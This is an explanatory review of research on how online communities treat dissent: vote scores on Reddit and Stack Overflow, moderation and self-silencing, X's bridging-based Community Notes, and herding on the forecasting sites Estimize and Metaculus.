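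### When voters reward dissent

*Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* (Mellody, 2025) found that dissenting comments often score higher than agreeing ones. The study uses r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who behaved badly. Commenters reply with a verdict, usually that the poster is or is not at fault. After 18 hours, the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one.

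The main analysis covers about 6.8 million comments from 2022. Mellody calculated which verdict was ahead when each comment appeared and classified the comment as agreeing with that verdict or dissenting from it. He then compared the final scores of the two groups, adjusting for each comment's length, when it appeared, the number of competing comments and the scores of its author's other comments.

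| Consensus when the comment appeared | Score of dissenting comments compared with agreeing ones |
|---|---|
| Very weak (two standard deviations below average) | 14% lower |
| Weak (one below) | 34% higher |
| Average | 28% higher |
| Strong (one above) | 4% higher |
| Very strong (two above) | No significant difference |

Mellody's explanation is that groups first want to establish a view, then want to test it, and finally stop caring whether comments agree or dissent once the matter seems settled. He had expected voters to favor agreement again at the end, but in his main model they did not. Comment length also mattered most at the start. When consensus was very weak, doubling a comment's length was associated with a score 28% higher if it agreed and 22% higher if it dissented. Length made almost no difference when consensus was very strong.

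Mellody measured consensus by multiplying the majority's share by the logarithm of the number of comments, so the measure depends heavily on thread size. A 95% majority among 10 comments comes to about 2.2, while a 51% majority among 100 comments comes to about 2.3 and counts as the stronger consensus. The changing treatment of dissent may partly reflect how busy the thread was, even though Mellody adjusted for the general effect of thread size on scores.

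To get closer to cause and effect, Mellody also looked at what happened when the original poster first commented on their own thread. The poster often adds information, and he found that the consensus became stronger at that moment. If consensus affects how people treat dissent, the scores of dissenting comments should also change abruptly then. He compared comments from the 150 minutes before the poster's first comment with those from the 150 minutes after.

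Before the poster commented, dissenting comments scored much lower than agreeing ones, with typical scores of about 2.1 and 4.5 (the average logarithms of the scores were 0.74 and 1.51). Afterwards, dissenting comments scored slightly higher, with typical scores of about 4.4 and 4.2 (average logarithms of 1.48 and 1.44).

Posters do not comment at random, and they might be more likely to comment when the verdict is going against them. Mellody adjusted for this and found a similar result. A harder problem is that the poster's comment can reveal new facts. If a poster reveals that they had apologized before the argument, commenters who then challenge the majority may have a better case. Voters treated dissent differently after the poster commented, but the study does not show whether the stronger consensus or the new information was responsible.

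The study also leaves out every comment with a final score below 1. Mellody excluded them because the community's rules reserve downvotes for irrelevant comments. But if some members use downvotes to express disagreement, the most heavily downvoted dissent is missing. Suppose six dissenting comments score 10 each, four score −5, and all the agreeing comments score 8. The average dissenting comment scores 4, half as much as an agreeing one. Removing the negative scores raises that average to 10, so dissenting comments appear to score 25% higher than agreeing ones.

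There is also no known right answer to whether someone behaved badly in a family argument. Mellody leaves to future research whether rewarding dissent at some stages makes decisions more accurate. His results show that voters do not always punish disagreement, at least among comments they have not voted down. But voters on r/AmItheAsshole mostly judge strangers, and may have less reason to defend the majority's verdict than members of a research forum have to defend beliefs their work depends on.

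### How votes affect authors

Votes can also influence who keeps posting. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, randomly gave upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who did not. The share who answered someone else's question was 18.4%, compared with 16.3%, and a second upvote had no further effect.

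Part of the effect on answering came from visibility. An upvote raised a question's rank, which made someone more likely to answer it, and people who received help were apparently more willing to help others. If voters favor views they share, this could gradually encourage members of the majority to contribute more than dissenters, although the experiment did not test this possibility.

Downvotes do not necessarily drive people away. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Deolankar, Fong and Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. People who post controversial opinions may attract more downvotes and also post more anyway, so the researchers compared karma losses of the same size, some more noticeable than others. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 changes the first digit, which makes it easier to notice than a fall from 102 to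 100.

Users whose karma loss was more noticeable were more likely to post again, and they kept posting in the communities that had downvoted them. Fong explains this as an attempt to win back karma. When a strongly worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the subject.

This is reassuring if a dissenter returns with the same argument in a calmer tone. But a dissenter could also regain karma by saying what the community likes to hear. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* reports that users learn which posts earn approval, and raises the possibility that a general move toward moderate opinions would itself be an echo chamber. The researchers measured the intensity of people's language, and that measure can't distinguish a dissenter who has become more polite from one who has given in.

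Removing the downvote button has mixed effects too. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, found that people wrote fewer but better reviews after a restaurant review site removed its downvote button. Restaurant reviewers don't usually have to challenge a group's shared beliefs, so it is uncertain whether dissenters on a research forum would respond the same way.

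### What a score measures

A comment's net score depends on how many people see it as well as on what they think of it:

net score = number of readers × (share who upvote − share who downvote)

Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment, and 6% upvote it while 2% downvote it, for a score of 40. A later comment reaches only 200 people, of whom 10% upvote it and 1% downvote it. Its score is 18, although its net share of upvotes is 9%, compared with 4% for the early comment. These shares are also imperfect measures of quality, because votes depend on whether readers agree with the comment and are influenced by the score already shown, which is called herding. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) tries to correct for both position and herding in votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack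 Overflow. According to the paper, an earlier method could correct only for herding.

Scores still contain some information about what people prefer. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) showed people pairs of images from Reddit without their scores and asked which they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This rose to nearly 90% when one image came from the lower half of its community's scores and the other from the top 5%, so a large difference in score is better evidence of preference than a small one. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) similarly found that popularity on Reddit and the technology site Hacker News generally rose with estimated quality, but that articles of similar quality could differ greatly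 in popularity. Both studies measured quality by what people liked, however, and readers may like a mistaken argument.

A high score can also overstate how many people have checked a claim. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analyzed 198,275 votes in elections for Wikipedia administrators, where each voter can add a short public reason. Later voters cited less evidence and more often simply endorsed what others had said, with phrases such as "per nom", meaning "for the nominator's reasons". If they were only joining the winning side, this would have happened more when the result looked settled, but it did not. Once the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written, a voter's place in the order no longer mattered. Late voters may have reasonably thought there was little left to add.

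Administrators elected with more of these deferential votes were no less active and no more likely to lose the position for misconduct. The community apparently chose just as well, but its large majorities reflected fewer independent assessments than votes. Chen and colleagues identified deference with word lists and have not yet checked the results against human readers' judgments. On most forums, upvotes come without reasons, so nobody can tell whether a voter checked a post carefully or endorsed it quickly.

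A comment's score reflects its exposure, timing and quality, as well as how many readers agree with it, but the score alone does not show how much each factor contributed. A forum could publish how many people had read a comment, which would help readers allow for exposure, and could record agreement separately. Neither change would show whether the comment was correct. Checking correctness requires questions with known outcomes, such as those on forecasting platforms, where researchers can test whether forecasts with highly rated reasons are more accurate.

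## Field studies of removal, self-silencing and cross-camp rating

A thread may be missing comments that moderators removed and opinions that members never posted, and nobody can vote on either. The studies below took place in live communities or imitated them closely. Most measured participation, willingness to speak, the quality of what people wrote or how far posts spread. Only a few experiments, all on readers of corrections, measured what people believed.

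### Opinions that members keep to themselves

In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look rarer than it is, so more of the people who share it keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence. Unlike the self-censorship that Loury described, it does not require anyone to suspect dissenters of hostile motives.

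Researchers can't find unspoken opinions by reading posts, so *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* surveyed members of political communities on Reddit.

1. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model, propose 40 controversial topics that would suit two large communities, r/politics and r/worldnews, with two opposing views on each. Existing threads would have been a poor source, since they leave out whatever members avoid.
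2. After the researchers and active members had weeded out unclear or irrelevant topics, 30 remained. The researchers picked 11 at random, including abortion rights and military spending.
3. Participants named the communities they belonged to and chose topics relevant to each. They picked the view they agreed with and rated how far most other members would agree.
4. They then imagined a thread in which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account.

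The analysis covered 439 responses from 58 people in 12 communities. It excluded views that the participant thought the community should not allow. A view counted as a minority view if the participant believed that most members disagreed with it or were neutral.

Participants said they were likely to post 27.9% of their minority views and 52.8% of their majority views. Since nearly half of the majority views also went unspoken, much of the silence had nothing to do with being outnumbered. The gap varied by topic. On affirmative action, participants were about four times as likely to share a majority view as a minority one, while on drone warfare they were more likely to share a minority view.

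Suppose 30 of a community's 100 members hold a minority view, and everyone speaks at the rates in the survey. About 8 members of the minority and 37 of the majority will post, so the minority view will make up about 18% of the opinions posted. Something similar may happen on r/politics, where 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal but 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Some of that difference could arise because liberal members post more links.

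Participants said they were likely to upvote 53.3% of the minority views that they would not post themselves, but they can do this only if someone else posts the view first. These answers describe an imagined situation, and people may behave differently in a real thread. The survey measured willingness to speak on political questions that mostly have no correct answer, so it can't show whether the missing opinions would have made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

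### Whether removal protects minorities or silences them

The same researchers had expected active moderation to protect people with minority views and so make them more willing to speak, but their results pointed to a chilling effect.

In a study of 12 communities, participants were less willing to post a minority view where moderators had removed a larger share of posts over two years. A removal rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a drop in willingness of about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to post a majority view hardly changed with the removal rate, and the difference between the two associations was statistically significant (p = .03). Participants were more willing to post minority views in communities they saw as more diverse.

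The researchers suggest that people may fear having their own posts removed. Moderators often don't explain their decisions, and users whose posts disappear tend to blame unpopular opinions or political bias, even when they broke an ordinary rule. If this fear is the cause, moderators could reduce the chilling effect by explaining removals, without removing fewer posts.

This is weak evidence that removal causes silence. It rests on only 12 removal rates, which don't distinguish spam from dissent, and communities that need a lot of moderation may also be unpleasant for people in the minority. A community's purpose may matter more than how much its moderators remove. Moderators removed the most posts (41.5%) on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and the fewest (16.0%) on r/conspiracy. Yet these were the only two communities where some participants were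 more willing to post a view as part of a minority than to post it elsewhere as part of a majority.

Removing a post can also change how its author behaves later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which deleting rule-breaking posts and explaining removals reduced later violations, while temporary bans could lead users to post more, and at lower quality. But users who stop breaking the rules may still hold the same beliefs.

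### Telling newcomers the rules

A randomized experiment gives better evidence on whether visible moderation frightens people away. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test on r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers that discusses research papers. The test ran for 29 days and covered 2,190 threads, and software placed a message at the top of a randomly chosen portion of them. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and mentioned that the community had 1,200 moderators. The moderators avoided learning which threads displayed it.

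The message increased comments from newcomers by 70% on average. It also raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules from 52.5% to about 60.5%. At those rates, threads that would normally attract 100 newcomer comments would attract about 170 with the message. Moderators would accept about 103 of them instead of 52, and remove about 67 instead of 48. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen, so the message might not suit a forum short of moderators.

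Clear rules can therefore attract people even when they come with a threat of removal. But the message banned only certain kinds of comment, such as jokes, and didn't ban any opinions. The experiment measured participation and compliance, but not how many of the removed comments were dissent or whether readers learned more about science. It also can't show whether the message made newcomers behave better or led better-behaved newcomers to comment.

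A gentler intervention is to remind members to stay civil and on topic. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) tested this in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Members of two communities received the reminders, members of two earned $2 for each day they commented, and members of the other two received neither. The payments made participation somewhat more equal. The reminders had no detectable effect on participation or the toxicity of comments, and neither intervention detectably changed political attitudes or how much people thought they knew.

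This result is compatible with Matias's. Discussions in the six communities were already civil, so reminders could hardly improve them. Unlike the moderators of r/science, the researchers did not enforce the norms by removing or penalizing toxic comments. With only two communities in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

Its findings on who spoke are more informative. People who never commented were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful, which supports the case for removing abuse. But among those who did comment, the people who saw the most toxicity wrote the most, and so did those who felt furthest from the group's opinion. The spiral of silence predicts the opposite of that last finding. A forum may lose its hesitant dissenters and keep its most combative ones, which would give other members a poor impression of the case against their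 view.

### Politically mixed teams

Dissenters who stay can improve what a community produces. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), using more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They measured a team's polarization as the variance of its editors' scores.

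More polarized teams had better articles in all three subjects, after adjustment for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the others. But one unit is the full difference between a team of identical editors and one split evenly between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model used the same scale, a 0.04 increase would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and 2% to 3% for the others.

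Judging by the discussions behind the articles, the mixed teams argued at greater length but with fewer toxic outbursts, focused on fewer topics, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, such as those requiring a neutral point of view and banning original research. James Evans, one of the researchers, told University of Chicago News that without such rules a community could become toxic, with shorter conversations and lower quality. Like most of the discussion groups described earlier, Wikipedia's editors have to agree on a shared result.

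The study measured quality with a model built by Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, that graded each article from its content. Teplitskiy told Nautilus that the criteria included being readable, comprehensive and well-sourced. An article could meet all of these and still contain false claims, so a high grade did not mean the article was accurate. Editors also chose what to work on, so good articles may have attracted people from both political sides. The estimates of editors' politics were rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party identification of 28 editors who answered a survey.

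In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the political mix of pairs. The 432 participants each wrote a short note adding context to a misleading political post, then revised it with a partner over chat. Experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.9 for individual notes to 3.4 for joint ones, although part of the gain may have come from having a second try.

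When the post came from a Republican account, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points and all-Republican pairs by 0.11. On posts from Democratic accounts, mixing parties made no difference. Whether partners knew each other's party had a more consistent effect. Pairs improved their notes by 0.76 points when they didn't know and by only 0.16 when they did, and raters from both parties saw the same pattern. This suggests that disagreement is more useful when people don't know which camp it comes from, which may be hard to arrange on a small forum where the regulars know one another's views.

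A disagreeing partner can also be an AI. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) describes an experiment in which 893 people revised their notes after GPT-4 had supported, restated or argued against them. Counterarguments produced the largest gains in rated helpfulness, but people were less likely to engage with them.

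### How bridging-based ranking works

The notes in these experiments imitate Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful. Under this method, called bridging-based ranking, a large camp can't publish a note by outvoting a small one.

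The software does not ask raters about their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom by fitting a simple equation to everyone's past ratings, in which 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Positions lie on a line with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. This product accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, so the note's helpfulness score reflects only the remaining support. Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that X's main model requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position less than 0.5 from the center, and that X applies further checks.

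Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty-six of the raters are in a left camp with position −1, and four are in a right camp with position +1. They are all equally generous, and the baseline is 0.30.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left raters who found it helpful | 36 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
| Right raters who found it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 75% |
| Position that fits the ratings | −0.5 | 0 |
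| Helpfulness that fits the ratings | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the equation predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the left camp and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the right camp, which matches the ratings exactly. Until February 2022, X used a simpler rule that required at least 84% of raters to rate a note helpful. Under that rule, X would have published Note A but not Note B, the opposite of the result under bridging.

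Note B would still need more ratings, because the model lowers the scores of notes that have few. Laprevotte calculates that its penalty on high scores works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Note B's score therefore falls to 0.45 × 40/49, or about 0.37. The note would need about 72 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after X changed the rule. Contributors became less sharply divided into two opposing groups, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators scored notes from after the change somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant (p = .155) with only 80 notes from each period. Other changes at X during those months could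 have affected the results.

### Accurate notes that never appear

The notes seem mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers. But bridging tests whether opposing camps agree, and they could agree on something false.

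The larger problem is that the system leaves out accurate notes. X publishes only about one note in ten. Many of the rest are presumably poor, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never reached the public. On a divisive subject, one camp can keep an accurate note from appearing simply by disliking it, as could have happened to Note A in the example above.

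Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters also divide along a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them little along the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But if the most divisive notes are as accurate as the least divisive ones, readers are missing corrections on questions where people disagree about whom to trust.

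Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of published notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared, especially notes on health and politics. Notes attracted many more ratings once they became visible. Raters who usually agreed with a note's author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. The researchers attribute a substantial part of the losses to this negative reaction, though some of the notes may have deserved to disappear, since the first raters can be wrong.

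Other notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in his reconstruction of X's main model, and found that a third had high enough ratings but too few of them. He then tested a rule that compares new notes with ones X has already published. This rule would have added 35,945 notes over about ten months. Randomly selected raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published (85.8% and 86.5% positive ratings). Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in smaller languages appeared less often mainly because they received fewer ratings. A research forum with a few hundred active voters would probably have the same problem.

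X also gives raters a reason to conform. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, new contributors can write notes only after their ratings have matched the system's eventual verdicts often enough. This rule keeps out careless raters, but it could also teach people to predict the consensus instead of judging the note.

### Manipulation

When a system requires agreement between camps, one camp will find it hard to promote its own notes but easier to block others. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm suppressed only about 1% of helpful notes. It suppressed more when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side. Laprevotte reports that in these simulations a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they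 targeted.

His tests show how difficult it is to prevent accounts from both suppressing and promoting notes. Under X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0%. Adding his rule cut suppression to 5.6% but raised promotion to 17.7%. Which kind of abuse harms accuracy more depends on whether false notes mislead readers more than missing notes do. Accounts can also fake cross-camp agreement by pretending to belong to the opposing camp.

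### Effects on readers' beliefs

Most research on published notes measures how they affect the spread of posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. But many readers see a post before its note appears. Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts typically occur within about six hours.

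A few experiments have measured something closer to accurate belief. Chuai, Renault and colleagues cite research in which notes with context helped people identify misleading posts. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study by Kankham and Hou in which notes were particularly effective at reducing belief in rumors that people wanted to be true, while links to related news articles worked better for rumors that people feared. These experiments tested added corrections, and removing the false post might affect beliefs differently.

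People who wrote misleading posts showed no sign of learning from corrections. Chuai, Renault and colleagues studied 19,854 accounts, some whose posts had displayed a note and a comparison group whose notes had stayed hidden. They tracked what each group posted in the four weeks before and after a note appeared, or would have appeared. Corrected users did not post significantly less overall, nor did they post significantly fewer misleading posts, as judged by a language model. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts went on to post 10.2% more. The study measured only behavior, and people may keep posting claims they no longer believe.

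Publishing some corrections may also mislead readers about claims left uncorrected. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that someone had checked the claim. On X, about nine in ten posts with a proposed note never display one.

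## Forecasting platforms, where beliefs can be scored

On a forecasting platform, members state their beliefs as numbers, and the site later compares those numbers with what happened. Researchers can therefore measure the accuracy of individuals and the group directly, without relying on votes or expert grades. Most research on these platforms has examined how seeing other people's forecasts changes accuracy, so it is more relevant to hiding scores than to removing dissent.

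### What happened when Estimize users looked at the crowd

Estimize, founded in 2011, is a website where professional analysts, students and other members of the public forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. The site averages their forecasts into a consensus. Until late 2015, anyone who opened a company's page could see the consensus and every individual forecast before entering their own.

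Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's activity logs to identify which users had viewed the page before forecasting. Their main sample contains 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. For the average announcement, about 36% of forecasts came from people who had viewed the page for more than five seconds beforehand.

People who had looked were more accurate than people who forecast the same earnings without looking, by about 0.7 cents per share. But the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Its error would be about 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, which is large given a typical error of three cents. Da and Huang also split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the forecaster had looked, and the average forecast of those who had not was closer to the truth 59%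 of the time.

Seeing other people's forecasts can make individuals more accurate on average while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose a company's true earnings are 100 cents per share, and five users privately estimate 80, 95, 105, 110 and 115, which average 101. If they post in that order, and everyone after the first moves halfway toward the average of the forecasts already on the page, they post 80, 87.5, 94.4, 98.6 and 102.6. The average individual error falls from 11 cents to about 8, but the group's average drops to 92.6, so its error rises from 1 cent to more than 7. The first user's low estimate has pulled down the other four, and the high estimates no longer offset it. Da and Huang's data fit this account, since early errors were more likely to persist when later forecasters had looked at the page more.

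But people chose whether to look at others' forecasts. If those who knew little about a company looked more often, their ignorance, rather than the looking, could have made the consensus worse. Da and Huang therefore persuaded Estimize to run experiments.

### Hiding forecasts at random

In the second and third quarters of 2015, Estimize hid the forecasts for randomly selected stocks from randomly selected users. These users could still see each company's past earnings and the consensus of Wall Street analysts, but not the Estimize consensus or anyone else's forecast. After they submitted a "blind" forecast, the site showed them the hidden information and let them revise.

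Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one closest in time from a user who could see everything, and dropped pairs made more than 24 hours apart. This left 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each. The two groups of users had similar past accuracy and experience. In a smaller pilot with 13 stocks, Da and Huang also compared the same users' forecasts before and after the site restored the page.

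| Comparison | More accurate individuals | More accurate consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose to look and users who did not | Those who looked | Those who did not look, for 59% of announcements |
| Randomly blinded users and matched users who could see everything | Those who could see, by about 0.2 cents | Blinded users, for 62 of 103 announcements |
| The same users before and after the reveal | After the reveal, for 10 of 13 stocks | Before the reveal, for 10 of 13 stocks |

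The same pattern appears in all three comparisons, which strengthens the case that it is real. The standard deviation of forecasts was also about 11% lower among users who could see the page. The experimental evidence is weaker than the reported p-value implies, however. Da and Huang report a p-value below .0001 for the blind consensus winning 62 of 103 contests, but if each contest were a coin toss, it would win at least that many about 2% of the time.

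Most of the wins in the pilot were also small. For Apple, the blind consensus missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. The revised consensus was more accurate for only two stocks, Gilead and Chipotle, but it was almost 3 cents closer on Gilead. Its advantage on those two stocks canceled out the blind consensus's gains on the others, and both versions missed by an average of about 23 cents.

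The results convinced Estimize to make blind forecasting permanent in November 2015. Before the experiments, its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street's for 56.7% of the 1,641 stocks that Da and Huang could compare. In the year after the switch, it was more accurate for 64.1%, though other changes on the site could have contributed. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the increase was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could have been due to chance. Independent forecasts may help small groups most, because one early mistake makes up a larger share of what later users see.

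### Forecasters whom everyone reads

Da and Huang also tested whether prominent users led the crowd toward the truth. They measured prominence with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. On Estimize, a user scored highly if many others viewed their forecasts, especially if those viewers' own forecasts were widely viewed.

Users were more prominent if they made more forecasts, but not if they were more accurate. Prominent users still had a strong influence. When many of them had already posted, people who viewed the page gave even more weight to the consensus and less to their own information. The consensus also tended to rise when prominent users forecast above it.

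Prominent users' influence helped or hurt accuracy depending on whether they were right. Da and Huang used movements in a company's share price as a rough check. When the price fell, the final consensus became more accurate if prominent users lowered their forecasts and less accurate if they raised them.

A forum that totals each user's karma over time also tends to make frequent posters more prominent. Unlike most forums, Estimize records each person's errors, so it could give the most accurate users more influence instead.

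### When Metaculus hides its community forecast

Metaculus is a forecasting site that covers science, technology, geopolitics and other subjects. Its community forecast is a median of members' latest forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Metaculus hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias the rest. Later arrivals can see it unless they choose to hide it in their settings. On Estimize, even someone who arrives late has to make a first forecast without seeing the crowd's.

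Metaculus scores forecasts by the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, which means people can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. The site also computes a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a person's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Metaculus says it averages scores over the whole time a question is open to encourage people to update their forecasts.

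A proper scoring rule discourages people from misstating their beliefs, but it can still reward copying. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third copies the midpoint of 60% without thinking about the question. The copier's Peer score is about +6 if the event happens and about +14 if it doesn't. The copier beats the average score of the other two either way because the logarithmic score penalizes large errors heavily. The copier may be sincere, since the crowd's forecast is often the best available guide, but the copied forecast gives the crowd no new information.

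In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued that Metaculus's older points system strongly encouraged copying. One of the two, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the community median on every question. They also proved that on any site that adds up Brier scores relative to other forecasters, entering the crowd's average is never worse than skipping the question.

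Copying also makes a group slower to respond to news. Suppose 10 people study a question and settle on 40%, and 15 others copy them. All 10 then move to 80% in response to news. The simple median of the 25 forecasts stays at 40% until some of the copiers update. It would look to an outsider as if most forecasters had considered the news and rejected it.

Metaculus has since made several changes that reduce this problem. It replaced the old points in late 2023. By default, it now withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms or changes it, which limits how long old copies can count. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus hides the community forecast for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions, specifically to prevent copying. It can also use a "spot" score, which normally counts only the forecast a person has in place when the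 community forecast first appears, so copying the community forecast can't improve that score.

### How much copying happens

Data from 626 Metaculus questions show little sign that herding increased as more people forecast. The questions were yes-or-no and resolved within a year, and the data cover the first quarter of each question's lifetime. If later forecasters had mostly copied the median, the forecasts should have bunched together as more people joined, but their spread barely changed. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points after four people had forecast, 21 points after eight and 21 points after 32.

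The community forecast also kept shifting, by an average of 7.2 percentage points between the 8th and 16th forecasters and 7.4 points between the 16th and 32nd. New forecasters were apparently adding either their own judgment or news that had come out since.

This test would catch a rush of people copying the median, but it could miss milder herding. If everyone moved a fifth of the way toward the crowd from the start, the range would be narrower than it should be but would not keep shrinking. Some copying does seem to happen, since Metaculus users choose the exact median unusually often, even when it isn't a round number.

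The results from Metaculus and Estimize don't necessarily conflict. Da and Huang could see who had looked at the crowd's forecast and could randomly hide it, while the Metaculus data show only how the forecasts changed as people joined. Metaculus may also have given the community forecast a better start by initially hiding it. Without an experiment on Metaculus, it is hard to say whether hiding the forecast for longer would make it more accurate.

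### Why forecasters may keep information to themselves

A competition for accuracy can discourage people from explaining their forecasts. On any Metaculus question, the Peer scores of all participants add up to zero, so someone who posts a useful fact helps competitors improve and lowers their own score. Sempere and Lawsen made this argument about forecasting tournaments in general, and suggested that it might explain why most forecasts on another site, Good Judgment Open, had blank comments. They also warned that competitors could gain by posting misleading information, though they did not consider this an urgent problem at the time.

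Metaculus partly makes up for this by rewarding comments separately, with medals and a weekly selection of six top comments. A comment's ranking is based 40% on upvotes, 40% on "change my mind" votes, and 20% on votes on the importance of any key factors it lists. Only votes from the first seven days count.

A "change my mind" vote is an unusual reward for dissent, because a comment that repeats what readers already believe is unlikely to earn many. But the vote measures persuasion, and a comment can persuade people of something false. Unlike a forum that doesn't collect forecasts, Metaculus could check whether persuasion made readers more accurate by comparing their forecasts from before and after the vote once the outcome was known.

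### Teams that share reasons

The Good Judgment Project tested what happens when forecasters discuss their reasons as well as see each other's forecasts. The project won a tournament on forecasting world politics that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned some of the project's forecasters to work alone and others to work in online teams, where they could share information and argue about questions.

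Team members were more accurate than individuals. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, put their advantage at 23% in his 2015 book *Superforecasting*. A 23% reduction would turn a Brier score of 0.20 into about 0.15. The project also put its best performers, called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

Estimize users also became more accurate as individuals when they saw what others thought, and only the consensus became less accurate, so the Estimize results may not contradict this result. The most informative test of collective belief would compare the average of many teams with the average of equally many people working alone. Teams may do well on that test too, since averaging the answers of separate discussion groups worked well in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues.

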